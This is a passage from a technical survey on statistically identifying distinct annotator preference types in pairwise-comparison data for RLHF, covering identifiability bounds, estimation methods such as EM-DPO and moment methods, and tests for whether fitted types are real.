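A similar check works for Bradley–Terry types. Kruskal's condition uses the rank of each block separately, so it is enough that no block contains a cycle by itself. For example, five pairs among four items always include a cycle, but no block contains one if A–B and C–D are in the first block, A–C and B–D in the second, and A–D in the third. The reward gaps within each block can then vary independently, so for almost all rewards the ranks are as large as the number of answer patterns allows. Five linked answers about four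 items therefore generically identify three or four types. The triangle A–B, B–C and A–C, with one pair in each block, passes the check for two types.

A longer list of items does not require more answers from each annotator. Once the analyst has identified the types from the first few pairs, they can add another pair by asking some annotators about it along with the pairs in one large block. The new pair's win probabilities then solve a system of linear equations. Gordon, Jahn and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions*, use this step to extend their results to long lists of questions.

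### Three answers about random pairs

Allman and colleagues' bound assumes that all annotators compare the same pairs. If different annotators compare different pairs, the answers from the whole population form a larger table, and three comparisons per annotator can identify many more than two types.

Suppose each annotator receives pairs drawn independently at random, so the same pair may come up twice. Vandermeulen and Scott (2016), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models*, study grouped observations, where all observations in a group come from the same hidden distribution. They prove that if the K distributions are linearly independent, three observations per group are enough, a result they trace to Allman and colleagues. With four, no other mixture with a finite number of components matches the true one, so the data also determine the number of types.

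Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, apply the same structure to preferences. They code answers as +1 and −1 and express the averages of single answers, of products of two answers, and of products of three answers in terms of the types' shares and win probabilities. They assume the types' lists of win probabilities are linearly independent and that the compared pairs connect all the items. They recover each type's win probabilities, then convert these into item weights.

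For Bradley–Terry types, linear independence is a mild assumption. If the pool contains N different pairs and K is at most N + 1, then K types have linearly independent answer distributions for almost all rewards. This is because no combination of a constant and the win probabilities σ(r_i − r_j), with fixed coefficients that are not all zero, is zero for all rewards. If one were, differentiating it once with respect to r_i and once with respect to r_j would leave only the term for the pair i–j, so that term's coefficient would be zero. The same applies to every pair, so the constant would be zero too.

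Three random comparisons per annotator are therefore generically enough to identify up to 11 types when there are five items, which form ten pairs. Anonymous single comparisons of the same items allow two types.

Annotators also do not need to see the same pair twice. Suppose the pool of pairs is split into three groups, and each annotator answers one random pair from each group. A group of K − 1 pairs generically has rank K, and a group of one pair has rank 2. Groups of K − 1, K − 1 and 1 pairs satisfy Kruskal's condition, so a pool of 2K − 1 different pairs is enough. For eight types that is 15 pairs, all the pairs among six items, and each annotator still answers only three.

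### When no exceptions are acceptable

Generic results leave out populations that may be common in practice, such as those whose types differ in only one respect. A guarantee for every population raises the number of answers needed per annotator to 2K − 1, a number that appears in three designs.

In the simplest design, each annotator compares the same pair T times. The answers determine the averages, across annotators, of the first T powers of the win probability. K types have K win probabilities and K − 1 free shares, or 2K − 1 unknowns. With fewer than 2K − 1 answers per annotator, different populations can produce the same distribution of answers. Suppose half the annotators choose the first item 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. In a second population, 36% of annotators choose it 90% of the time and the other 64% choose it 27.5% of the time. If each annotator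 answers twice, then in both populations 34% choose the first item twice, 34% choose the second item twice and 32% choose each once. A third answer distinguishes the populations, because 26.0% of annotators choose the first item three times in the first population and 27.6% do in the second.

In *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022), Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher credit Teicher with proving that 2K − 1 repetitions are sufficient. Gordon and colleagues credit 1960s work by Teicher and Blischke with showing that at least that many are necessary.

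In the second design, everyone answers the same set of distinct questions. *Hadamard Extensions and the Identification of Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2021) calls a question separated if each type has a different probability of giving a particular answer. A Bradley–Terry comparison is separated if no two types have the same reward gap between the two items. Gordon and colleagues show how to recover K types from 2K − 1 separated questions, using two blocks of K − 1 questions and one extra question.

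A block of K − 1 separated questions always has rank K. To isolate one type, we assign each of the other K − 1 types its own question in the block. For any type, we then take its win probability on each question, subtract the assigned type's win probability, and multiply the differences. The product is zero for every type except the one we want to isolate. Since such a product exists for every type, the types' lists of pattern probabilities are linearly independent. Kruskal's theorem then applies with ranks K, K and 2 whenever the questions are separated.

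Fewer than 2K − 1 separated questions are not always enough to identify the types, because different questions can have identical win probabilities for every type. For example, the response pairs for different prompts could have the same reward gap within each type, and asking all of these questions would then be equivalent to repeating one of them.

For the third design, random pairs, Vandermeulen and Scott prove that 2K − 1 answers are enough for any K different distributions and that 2K − 2 are too few for some. The types don't need to be well separated. Two types may agree on most pairs, as long as they differ on at least one that annotators compare. The lower limit also applies to Bradley–Terry types. Suppose all types are indifferent among all items except A, and differ only in how much they value A. Then A beats every other item with the same probability within a type, and answers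 about other pairs are coin tosses, so the data are no more useful for identifying the types than repeated answers to one question.

| Types | Almost every population, random pairs | Almost every population, same pairs for everyone | Every population | Every population, number of types unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 16 |

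Each entry is a number of linked answers per annotator that is enough to identify the types without a linear reward model. The numbers in the first column of answers hold only if there are at least two, three, three and five items, in row order. The last column applies when pairs are drawn at random or one pair is repeated. Vandermeulen and Scott show that, in these cases, 2K answers rule out rival populations with any finite number of types.

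Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher give a bound that covers the cases between 3 and 2K − 1 answers. They show that if every k of the K distributions are linearly independent, (2K − 1)/(k − 1) answers per annotator are enough. For example, with eight types and three items, there are three pairs, so at most four types can be linearly independent. This means k = 4 for almost all rewards, and five random comparisons per annotator are enough.

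Vandermeulen and Scott also show that two answers are enough under a condition they call joint irreducibility. It requires that a weighted sum of the types' distributions can be a probability distribution only if none of the weights is negative. Bradley–Terry types with finite rewards never satisfy this condition. Every type gives every answer a positive probability, so weights of 1 + ε on the first type and −ε on the second still produce a valid distribution when ε > 0 is small enough. The two-answer results for Bradley–Terry types therefore rely on the form of the model instead of joint irreducibility.

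### Recovering one annotator's preferences

None of these numbers is enough to determine what one particular annotator wants. In the linear model, each pair gives one equation for a person's β,

β·d = ln(P/(1 − P)),

where d is the difference in features and P is the probability that this person picks the first response. This is why Chidambaram and colleagues need at least as many different pairs as features. Two answers from each of a million people can reveal how β is distributed, while two answers from one person give at most two equations for that person's β, and only if P is known exactly.

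A single answer does not reveal P, so the number of comparisons needed in practice is much higher. A person with a reward gap of 1 picks the first response 73% of the time, and estimating that gap to within a standard error of 0.2 takes about 130 independent answers. If there are ten features and each pair varies only one of them, this person would have to answer about 1,300 questions.

A theorem by Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, suggests that a few comparisons per person may be useless even for learning what people have in common. In their model, each person has an ideal item and prefers whichever of two items is closer to it. People have different ideals but share one measure of distance, which determines how much each feature and each combination of features matters. They prove that if nobody makes more comparisons than there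 are features, and the items are in general position, the answers are compatible with every possible measure of distance. This holds even with infinitely many people who report exactly how much closer one item is than the other.

The proof relies on each new user adding F unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal point in a space with F features. Whatever measure of distance we propose, we can choose those coordinates to satisfy the user's equations if there are at most F equations.

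The theorem is compatible with recovering a whole population from two answers per person because it places no restriction on how ideal points relate to questions. Its proof adjusts each user's ideal point to suit the questions that user received. Assigning questions at random rules out most of these adjustments, because users who receive different questions must then have the same distribution of ideal points.

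If questions are assigned at random and the answers are exact numbers, as the theorem assumes, one answer per user is enough to determine the shared measure of distance. Averaging the answers to each question gives the same equations as one average user who answered all of them. Those equations have F(F + 1)/2 + F unknowns, which is 65 for ten features, so 65 suitably varied questions are enough if the average exists. The paper does not state this consequence. The theorem is still a reason for caution when people choose their own questions, because their preferences may then be related to the questions they choose.

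Wang and colleagues offer another way to ask each user few questions, which works when items fall into groups that each vary in only a few directions. Users who compare items within one group can together reveal how distance works in those directions, and with enough overlapping groups the analyst can assemble the full distance measure. The number of questions per user depends on the number of directions within a group, not on the total number of features.

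### Assigning an annotator to a known type

If the analyst already knows the types, assigning an annotator to one is much easier than recovering a free β. Suppose there are two types of equal size, and on each question one type chooses the first response 75% of the time and the other 25%. Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of one type by three, so the best rule is to assign the annotator to the type that most of their answers favour.

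| Answers per annotator | Annotators assigned to the wrong type |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 15.6% |
| 7 | 7.1% |
| 9 | 4.9% |
| 16 | 1.7% |

Nine answers per annotator are just enough to keep the error below 5%, and sixteen keep it well below. (With 16 answers, the rule settles an 8–8 tie by tossing a coin.) This error is an average, and it is higher for annotators whose answers split almost evenly. With nine answers, about 16% of annotators split 5–4, and the rule puts a quarter of them in the wrong group.

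The number of answers needed depends heavily on how much the types differ, but not on the number of features. If two types choose the first response 60% and 40% of the time, classifying annotators with a 5% error rate requires about 65 answers per annotator. An analyst can reduce this number by choosing questions on which the types disagree. For the brevity and thoroughness types, A against B is a better question than B against C, because the types choose A over B 80% and 20% of the time, but B over C 50% and 80% of the time.

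Chidambaram and colleagues tested their algorithm on both linked and single answers. They simulated users from survey results for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and gave each user 32 questions, more than the seven that guarantee recovery of four types. For each question, they drew the user's answer from the national distribution and paired it with a random rejected option. Averaged over the four countries, models trained for the inferred types predicted choices with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for models trained with the true country labels and 73.0% for a single model for everyone.

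Inferring the types therefore worked about as well as knowing them, but this is a weak test, because even knowing the country improved accuracy by only one point. In all four countries, though, the models for inferred types favoured the chosen answers more strongly than the models trained on country labels did. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have found hidden structure within the countries, but there are no hidden types to find, because every simulated user from a country draws answers from the same distribution.

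## How much data does estimating the types take, and by which methods?

When preferences are weak, single comparisons reveal the population's average rewards and almost nothing about its types. The reason is that the logistic curve is nearly a straight line around zero:

σ(x) = 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + …

Let m be the average reward gap across annotators on some pair. The share who choose the first response is then about 1/2 + m/4, and a single type with everyone's average rewards would produce the same share. The types matter only in the next term. Their effect is easier to read in log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the pooled share:

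pooled log-odds ≈ m − mV/4 − c/12.

Here V is the variance of the gap across annotators and c is the average cube of its deviation from m. Both corrections are third-order, so halving every reward gap divides them by eight. The term mV/4 means that disagreement shrinks the majority's lead, just as it would shrink if annotators agreed but had weaker preferences. If c were zero and V were the same on every pair, a single type with weaker preferences would fit perfectly. An analyst therefore has to find small differences in shrinkage between pairs.

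For the brevity and thoroughness types, the table gives the number of votes at which the evidence for more than one type reaches two standard errors. The weight that each type gives its favourite response varies across the table, while the other two responses keep a weight of 1.

| Favourite's weight | Favourite beats another response | Single comparisons: votes on each pair | Two linked comparisons: annotators |
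|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 97,000 | 120 |
| 2 | 67% | 3.6 million | 1,400 |
| 1.41 | 59% | 200 million | 20,000 |

For single comparisons, the test is whether the log-odds for A–B and B–C add up to those for A–C, as they must if there is only one type. For linked comparisons, the test is whether the same person's answers to A–B and B–C are correlated. This correlation is a second-order effect, so halving the strength of weak preferences means the linked test needs about 16 times as many annotators. The single-comparison test then needs about 64 times as many votes.

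Detecting a misfit is also much easier than measuring it. With a favourite's weight of 2, about 2,500 votes are enough to estimate the log-odds of A over C to within 10%, but measuring the misfit to within 10% takes about 90 million votes on each pair. Even then, the types could not be recovered, because three items do not identify them. Two more items would make almost every two-type population identifiable, but the new pairs would again provide information about the types only through third-order terms.

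### Moments of linked answers

Oh and Shah give an algorithm for linked answers that works for more than two types. The analyst fixes a pool of N pairs and shows each annotator T of them at random. Each answer counts as +1 or −1, and each pair the annotator did not see counts as 0. Type k has a profile P_k, which lists its average answer to each pair in the pool.

1. Multiply each annotator's answers to two different pairs, and average the products over annotators. After a correction for how often pairs appear together, this estimates the off-diagonal entries of the N × N matrix M₂ = Σ π_k P_k P_kᵀ. Products of three answers estimate a three-way table M₃ in the same way.
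2. Fill in the diagonal of M₂. An answer multiplied by itself is always 1, so the data do not supply these entries. But M₂ has rank K, and this restricts the diagonal enough to recover it from the other entries by repeated least squares.
3. Use the K leading eigenvectors of M₂ to change coordinates so that M₂ becomes the identity matrix. In these coordinates the profiles, each multiplied by the square root of its type's share, are perpendicular and have length 1. The change also shrinks M₃ from N × N × N entries to K × K × K.
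4. Split the small table into K perpendicular components. A component's size is 1/√π_k, which gives the type's share, and its direction gives the type's profile.
5. For each type, set up a random walk that moves from item i to item j with probability proportional to the estimated chance that j beats i. The long-run fraction of time the walk spends at an item is that item's weight. This last step is an existing ranking method called RankCentrality.

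The fifth step works because moves between items balance. If the walk is at each item i a fraction w_i of the time, it moves from i to j at a rate proportional to w_i·w_j/(w_i + w_j). Swapping i and j leaves this expression unchanged, so the walk moves equally often in both directions and the fractions stay constant.

Oh and Shah's guarantee has three conditions:

- **C1.** M₂ has rank K, which means that the K profiles are linearly independent.
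- **C2.** The pool is large enough. N must be at least a constant times K^3.5·μ⁶·(σ₁/σ_K)^4.5, where σ₁ and σ_K are the largest and smallest nonzero singular values of M₂. The number μ, called the incoherence, is large when a few pairs carry most of the information.
- **C3.** The comparison graph is connected. The error bound also gets worse if the random walk takes a long time to spread over the graph.

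C1 excludes opposite types, because their profiles are negatives of each other, and people who click at random, because their profile is all zeros. Linked answers can identify populations containing these types, so the problem comes from how the answers are coded. Adding a dummy question to which everyone answers +1 would fix it, because the profiles (P, 1) and (−P, 1) are linearly independent whenever P is not zero.

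When the types have similar shares and clearly different profiles, a pool of about n log n pairs is enough, and the number of annotators required grows like

K^3.5 · n³ · (log n)⁴.

K must also be much smaller than n^(2/7), which is 3.7 for 100 items. Oh and Shah do not give the constant in front of the rate. If it were 1, two types and 100 items would require about five billion annotators. The theorem is valuable because it shows that the number of annotators needed grows only as a power of K and n, but it is not usable for planning data collection.

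Asking each annotator more questions reduces the number of annotators the theorem requires. In Oh and Shah's example with two types, the required number is inversely proportional to T, the number of answers each annotator gives, so the total number of answers stays about the same. The total may fail to fall only because of a limitation of the proof. An annotator who gives T answers supplies about T²/2 pairs of answers known to come from the same person, so many answers from each annotator should be more informative than the same total spread over more people.

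### Grouping annotators by net wins

If each annotator answers many questions, an analyst can group the annotators first and then estimate each group's rewards. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) gives a four-step algorithm for K equally large types among U annotators, each of whom compares a random selection of pairs from n items.

1. Split the comparisons at random into two overlapping sets, one for grouping annotators and one for estimating rewards.
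2. For each annotator, compute every item's net wins, the number of comparisons it won minus the number it lost.
3. Stack the net-win lists into a matrix, replace it with its best approximation of rank K, and group annotators whose rows are close together.
4. Fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each group by maximum likelihood.

Net wins compress n(n−1)/2 possible answers into n numbers with little loss because of the same straight-line approximation that makes single comparisons uninformative. With answers coded as +1 and −1, the average answer to a pair is about half the reward gap, so a type's list of average answers depends almost linearly on its n − 1 free rewards. Wu and colleagues show that the approximation remains usable even for annotators who always follow their ranking. With many items, the angle between these annotators' answers and the nearest list that is exactly linear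 in the rewards is arccos √(2/3), or about 35 degrees.

The compression removes most of the noise. If annotators answer a fraction q of all pairs, it raises the distance between two types, relative to the noise in one annotator's answers, from order √q to order √(qn), apart from a logarithmic factor. Without compression, this ratio is small unless people compare nearly all pairs. In simulations with 1,200 annotators and 1,200 items, grouping by net wins needed far fewer comparisons than standard spectral clustering of the raw answers, and k-means clustering of the raw answers never came close to the true groups.

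The theorem requires about

K · max(n, U) · log n · (log U)²

comparisons per type. At that level, all but a fraction 1/log U of each type's annotators end up in the right group, and the reward estimates for most annotators have a relative error of order 1/log U. Misplaced annotators do limited damage, since the bound on the error in a group's rewards grows only in proportion to the fraction of misplaced people.

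When K is small, no method could succeed with far fewer comparisons. Even if the analyst knew everyone's type, each type would require a number of comparisons at least proportional to n, because it has n − 1 rewards to estimate. Learning about every annotator also takes at least one answer from each, or U in total.

With two types, 1,200 annotators and 1,200 items, the theorem's constant of 512 would require each person to compare about half of the 719,400 pairs. The simulations needed far less data. With 120 annotators, 120 items and up to eight types, about 360 comparisons per person were enough for estimates close to the true rewards.

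Wu and colleagues draw each type's rewards independently at random, so any two types agree only by chance. Types that agree on most things and differ on one would be closer together and harder to separate. The method also assumes that everyone compares items from one list, whereas RLHF annotators mostly see different prompts. In the linear reward model, a natural substitute for an annotator's list of net wins is the sum of the feature differences in their comparisons, each multiplied by the answer of +1 or −1. If every item has its own feature, this sum is exactly the list of net wins.

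### Expectation–maximization

Expectation–maximization (EM) avoids putting each annotator in one group. It starts from a guess about the types and alternates between two steps.

In the E-step, it computes the probability that annotator i belongs to type k, given all of that person's answers:

γ_ik = π_k · (probability of i's answers under type k) / Σ_l π_l · (probability of i's answers under type l).

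In the M-step, the algorithm sets type k's new share to the average of γ_ik over annotators. It then refits type k's rewards to all annotators' answers, weighting annotator i's answers by γ_ik. An exact M-step never lowers the likelihood of the data.

One answer per annotator gives the E-step almost no information about which type the annotator belongs to. Suppose the only question is A against B, the true types choose A 80% and 20% of the time, and 56% of annotators choose A. EM starts with equal shares and a guess that the types choose A 60% and 50% of the time. Someone who chose A then belongs to the first type with probability 0.30/(0.30 + 0.25), or 54.5%, and someone who chose B with probability 0.20/(0.20 + 0.25), or 44.4%. Both are close to the starting share of 50%.

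The M-step changes the share of the first type to 50.1% and the two choice probabilities to 61% and 51%. These values reproduce the pooled 56% exactly, so the next E-step gives the same assignments and the algorithm stops. A different starting guess would lead to different types that fit equally well. If annotators compare several pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula links the pairs, but when preferences are weak the resulting evidence about types is again of third order.

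Now suppose each annotator answers ten questions like this one. Under the same starting guess, an annotator who chose the first response eight times has a 73% probability of belonging to the first type, while one who chose it twice has a 19% probability. If all annotators matched their type's average, one round of EM would move the guesses from 60% and 50% to 71% and 40%, and a second would move them to 80% and 23%, close to the true values of 80% and 20%.

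### EM with language models

EM-DPO, the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues, replaces each type's reward function with a language model. It begins with K copies of the same fine-tuned model, so memory use grows in proportion to K. A copy's implied reward for a response is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. The E-step uses these rewards to compute γ_ik, and the M-step trains each copy by direct preference optimization on all the comparisons, weighted by γ_ik. The researchers initialize the assignments with k-means clustering and run five rounds. They warn that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may settle at a saddle point, where the likelihood stops improving although better solutions exist.

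Their test with linked answers was the four-country simulation described earlier, which drew on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey results. Of the 1,500 training users, 15% came from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each user answered 32 questions, giving 48,000 comparisons in total. The researchers had GPT-4 write ten rephrasings of every question and held some out for validation and testing, so that the models could not succeed by memorising exact wording.

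| Accuracy | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True country labels | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Clusters of similar text | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| One model for all users | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

EM-DPO did better than the single model in Britain and Pakistan and worse in Indonesia and Mexico. The paper lists 256 evaluation examples in its settings. If each figure in the table was computed from that many, its standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, and most of the differences between methods are smaller than that. The simple clustering baseline did about as well as EM-DPO, although it sorted users into only two groups.

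EM-DPO did better on reward margin, which measures how much more strongly training has made the model favour chosen answers over rejected ones:

| Reward margin | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True country labels | 0.733 | 1.302 | 1.233 | 1.183 |
| EM-DPO | 0.853 | 1.474 | 1.558 | 1.617 |
| Clusters of similar text | 0.750 | 1.228 | 1.307 | 1.163 |
| One model for all users | 0.613 | 1.139 | 1.187 | 1.187 |

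Part of this lead may come from the scoring, which gives each country the score of whichever model in the set has the highest margin on that country's own evaluation data. The set has four models for EM-DPO, two for the clustering baseline, and one for the single-model baseline. The number of models cannot explain the lead over the models trained on country labels, since there were also four of those. That lead may exist because EM-DPO trains its models over five rounds, and further training can widen margins without making predictions more accurate.

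None of these scores measures how well the types were recovered. The true countries are known in the simulation, so one could compare the inferred shares with 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%, and check how often users from the same country were assigned to the same type. The paper reports neither check, and it gives no bound on the number of users or answers that EM-DPO needs.

### Estimation from full rankings

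For full rankings, a better starting point makes EM more reliable. Nguyen and Zhang (2023, *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*) turn each ranking into a list of zeros and ones that records which item in each pair ranked higher. They reduce these lists to a few dimensions, cluster them, and estimate each cluster's rewards by least squares on the log-odds. EM then starts from these estimates, and its M-step maximises the true likelihood.

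Many earlier versions of EM started at random and used a slow or inexact M-step. One popular shortcut treats the pairs within a ranking as if they were independent. This is faster on short lists, but Nguyen and Zhang point out that it can lead to a different answer even from the same starting point.

Their theorem covers the starting estimate. It assumes K equally large types whose rewards differ on L of the n items, with those rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution. The remaining items have a reward of zero for everyone. If L grows at least like some power of n, however small, the total error across all rewards is at most of order

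√(K² · n · log n / R)

for R rankings, multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. The number of rankings required is therefore roughly proportional to K²n, far below the n³ in Oh and Shah's rate, although each ranking of n items is itself a record of n − 1 choices. If L is much smaller, some annotators stay in the wrong cluster, and more rankings do not remove the resulting error.

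EM is meant to remove the remaining error, but Nguyen and Zhang have no guarantee that it will. EM converges to the true rewards if it starts close enough, but they do not say how close it must start.

In Nguyen and Zhang's experiments, the advantage of their method grew with the length of the list. For rankings of 10 kinds of sushi, its average log-likelihood on unseen rankings was −13.64, compared with −13.77 for an older exact version of EM. For rankings of 100 films, it reached −325.9 in about three hours. The shortcut based on pairs reached −329.6 in about eight hours, another approximate method reached −331.5 in 137 hours, and the older exact version did not finish. Nguyen and Zhang generated the film rankings from a table of viewers' ratings, after filling its gaps with a low-rank model. This may have made viewers look more alike than they are.

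For exactly two types, matching observed ranking frequencies is an alternative to EM. Zhao and colleagues prove that their method of this kind converges to the true types as the number of rankings grows, and in their tests it ran much faster than the older exact EM. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) extends this approach to incomplete rankings and leaves better algorithms for an arbitrary number of types to future work. Among the mixture papers that Fang and colleagues list in their 2026 survey, Nguyen and Zhang's is the most recent.

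### When the cost grows exponentially

All the rates above grow as a power of the number of types. Without further assumptions, the growth is exponential. Gordon and colleagues study K types who answer yes-or-no questions, where any two types differ by at least ζ in their probability of a yes on every question. For a fixed accuracy, and apart from a factor that depends on the smallest share, their algorithm needs at most

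(1/ζ)^(O(K))

respondents, where O(K) means at most a constant times K. Earlier algorithms had an exponent of order K² log K. They also prove that some populations require at least (1/(Kζ))^(Ω(K)) respondents whatever the algorithm, where Ω(K) means at least a constant times K. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023) calls their algorithm the best known and says that it nearly matches the known lower bounds.

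An example where every annotator answers the same question repeatedly shows where the exponent comes from. In one population, 25% of annotators choose the first response 35% of the time and the other 75% choose it 55% of the time. In a second population, 75% choose it 45% of the time and 25% choose it 65% of the time. As in the earlier example of repeated answers, distinguishing the two populations takes three answers per annotator, but here the difference is tiny. In the first population, 13.55% of annotators choose the first response all three times, compared with 13.70% in the second. The same construction for three types gives two populations that can be distinguished only with five answers per annotator, and the difference is even smaller.

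| Types | Answers per annotator | Annotators needed, types 20 points apart | Annotators needed, types 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 28,000 | 1.8 million |
| 3 | 5 | 680,000 | 710 million |

Each entry is the number of annotators, calculated with the binomial formula, at which the difference between the two populations reaches two standard errors. This problem can arise in any Bradley–Terry mixture if annotators see only one pair, or many pairs on which the types' reward gaps are the same.

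The methods with polynomial rates avoid it by assuming that different pairs reveal different things about the types. Wu and colleagues do this by drawing rewards at random, as do Nguyen and Zhang, and both methods rely on long records from each annotator. Oh and Shah's method needs only a few answers per annotator, but C2 makes the required pool of pairs grow as the types become more similar. The pool scales with the ratio σ₁/σ₂ to the power of 4.5. For two equally large types whose profiles have the same length and a cosine similarity of ρ, this ratio equals (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 the ratio is 3, so the pool must be about 140 times as large as for perpendicular profiles. At ρ = 0.9, when the two types agree about most things, it must be about 570,000 times as large.

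## How can one tell whether fitted types are real?

A fitting algorithm set to find two types will return two types, whatever made the annotators disagree, so a good fit is weak evidence that the types exist. With five items, a single Bradley–Terry model has four free rewards to match ten pooled percentages, so the percentages must satisfy six equations. A two-type mixture has nine unknowns, which leaves only one equation that the data could contradict.

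At least five other explanations can account for disagreement:

- Everyone has the same rewards, and answers vary by chance.
- Annotators cannot rank some pairs, but the interface forces them to pick a response.
- Everyone would order the responses the same way, but some annotators read carefully and others click quickly.
- One person's preferences change from prompt to prompt or from day to day.
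- Tastes vary gradually across the population, and the algorithm cuts the range into groups.

### The triangle test

The first explanation is the easiest to test. If A beats B with probability P, the odds are P/(1 − P). In a single Bradley–Terry model, these odds equal the ratio of the two items' weights, so going round any three items gives

odds(A beats B) × odds(B beats C) × odds(C beats A) = (w_A/w_B) × (w_B/w_C) × (w_C/w_A) = 1.

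A mixture usually breaks this rule, because it averages probabilities and not log-odds. For the pooled answers of the brevity and thoroughness types, the product is (56/44) × (62/38) × (32/68) = 0.977. Other populations depart further from 1:

| Population | A over B | B over C | A over C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity and thoroughness types | 56.0% | 62.0% | 68.0% | 0.98 |
| Three types with rotated rankings | 55.3% | 55.3% | 44.7% | 1.89 |
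| One ordering, but 30% click at random | 76.7% | 76.7% | 83.7% | 2.09 |
| One reward function, normal noise | 84.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 0.65 |
| Two opposite types of equal size | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |

In the second row, a third of annotators give A, B and C the weights 16, 4 and 1, another third give these weights to B, C and A, and the rest give them to C, A and B. About 120 votes on each pair would reveal this violation, while the first row would need nearly 100,000. The last row passes the test even though its types have opposite preferences.

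A violation rules out a single Bradley–Terry model, but it does not prove that people want different things. In the third row, the careful 70% have rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and nobody prefers a lower item to a higher one. In the fourth row, everyone has rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the noise follows a normal curve instead of a logistic one. An analyst who assumed logistic noise could fit that row exactly with two equally large types, neither of which exists. One would have reward gaps of 2.68 from A to B and 1.08 from B to C, and the other would have gaps of 1.08 and 2.68.

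A stricter test, which excludes both of these explanations, is to check whether the pooled comparisons violate strong stochastic transitivity, a property that Fang and colleagues describe. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. This holds whenever the win probability rises with the gap in a shared reward, whatever the shape of the curve. It also holds if each annotator's rewards are a common reward function multiplied by that person's level of care, because the pooled win probability still rises with the common gap.

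Only the rotated rankings fail the stricter test. Identical annotators could also produce this failure if each prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This might happen if they compare A with B on accuracy, B with C on tone, and C with A on length.

### Differences in care

Linked answers provide a better way to check whether care explains the disagreement. For each pair, count an answer as 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. If annotators differ only in care, the careful ones side with the majority more often on every pair, so answers to two different pairs can never have a negative covariance. (This follows from the definitions and is not a published test.)

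The brevity and thoroughness types fail this check, as they should. The majority prefers A to B and B to C. If the answers were independent, 34.7% of annotators would side with the majority both times. Only 30.4% do, and differences in care cannot produce this shortfall.

Differences in care can look like differences in values. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the other half. Clustering annotators by their ratings could therefore produce a "strict" type and a "permissive" type that differ partly in consistency. Random ratings average about 50, so careless people will look permissive on any set of prompts that careful people rate above 50.

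Carelessness probably does not fully explain why annotators are inconsistent, because Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among those who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of it, so developers cannot easily screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

### Repeated answers and an abstain option

Saravanan and colleagues ask what the data alone can show about disagreement, without assuming a Bradley–Terry model. They code a preference for the first response as +1, a preference for the second as −1, and an inability or refusal to choose as 0. For each question they define three quantities:

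- μ, the aggregate preference, is the average answer across the population.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance across annotators of each person's average answer.
- α, the non-binary mass, is the share of answers that are really 0.

When the interface forces a choice, they assume that people who would have answered 0 toss a fair coin. Anonymous single answers then determine μ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any values that satisfy

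0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The limits hold because an annotator who cannot choose between the two responses a fraction a of the time has an average answer between −(1 − a) and 1 − a. To show that every point in the region is possible, Saravanan and colleagues combine two extreme populations. In one, all annotators are alike, so τ is zero. In the other, some always prefer the first response, some always prefer the second, and the rest can never choose.

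A 70–30 vote, for example, means μ = 0.4. As many as 60% of the answers could then be coin tosses by people who had no preference, and τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84. A 50–50 vote could come from one noisy population, from two firmly opposed camps, or from people who cannot rank the responses. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that tries to distinguish any two of these cases using only such votes must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

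Repeated answers determine τ. The average product of two answers is μ² for two different annotators and μ² + τ for one annotator answering twice. Since two answers differ with probability (1 − average product)/2, τ is twice the gap between the two disagreement rates. When the brevity and thoroughness types compare A with B, two different annotators disagree 49.3% of the time and one annotator answering twice gives different answers 32% of the time, so τ is about 0.35. The repeats do not determine α, which could still be as high as 0.64.

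An abstain option determines α directly but leaves τ unknown. Collecting both kinds of data determines all three quantities. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare" also distinguish these two reasons for abstaining. Repeating questions with an abstain option shows whether the same people keep abstaining.

The assumption that undecided annotators flip a fair coin is generous, because if they tend to click on the longer response, even μ is wrong. A 60–40 vote for the longer response could occur when 40% of annotators prefer each response and the other 20% cannot decide and all pick the longer one. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey evidence that responses shift dramatically when people can answer "I don't know", which suggests that forced answers are common.

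A large τ does not prove that people want different things. With 30% random clickers, the comparison of A with B in the table above has a τ of 0.12, although nobody prefers B. Saravanan and colleagues caution that τ may reflect stable differences in how people read the task. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer with perfect consistency, so repeating questions will not reveal the misunderstanding.

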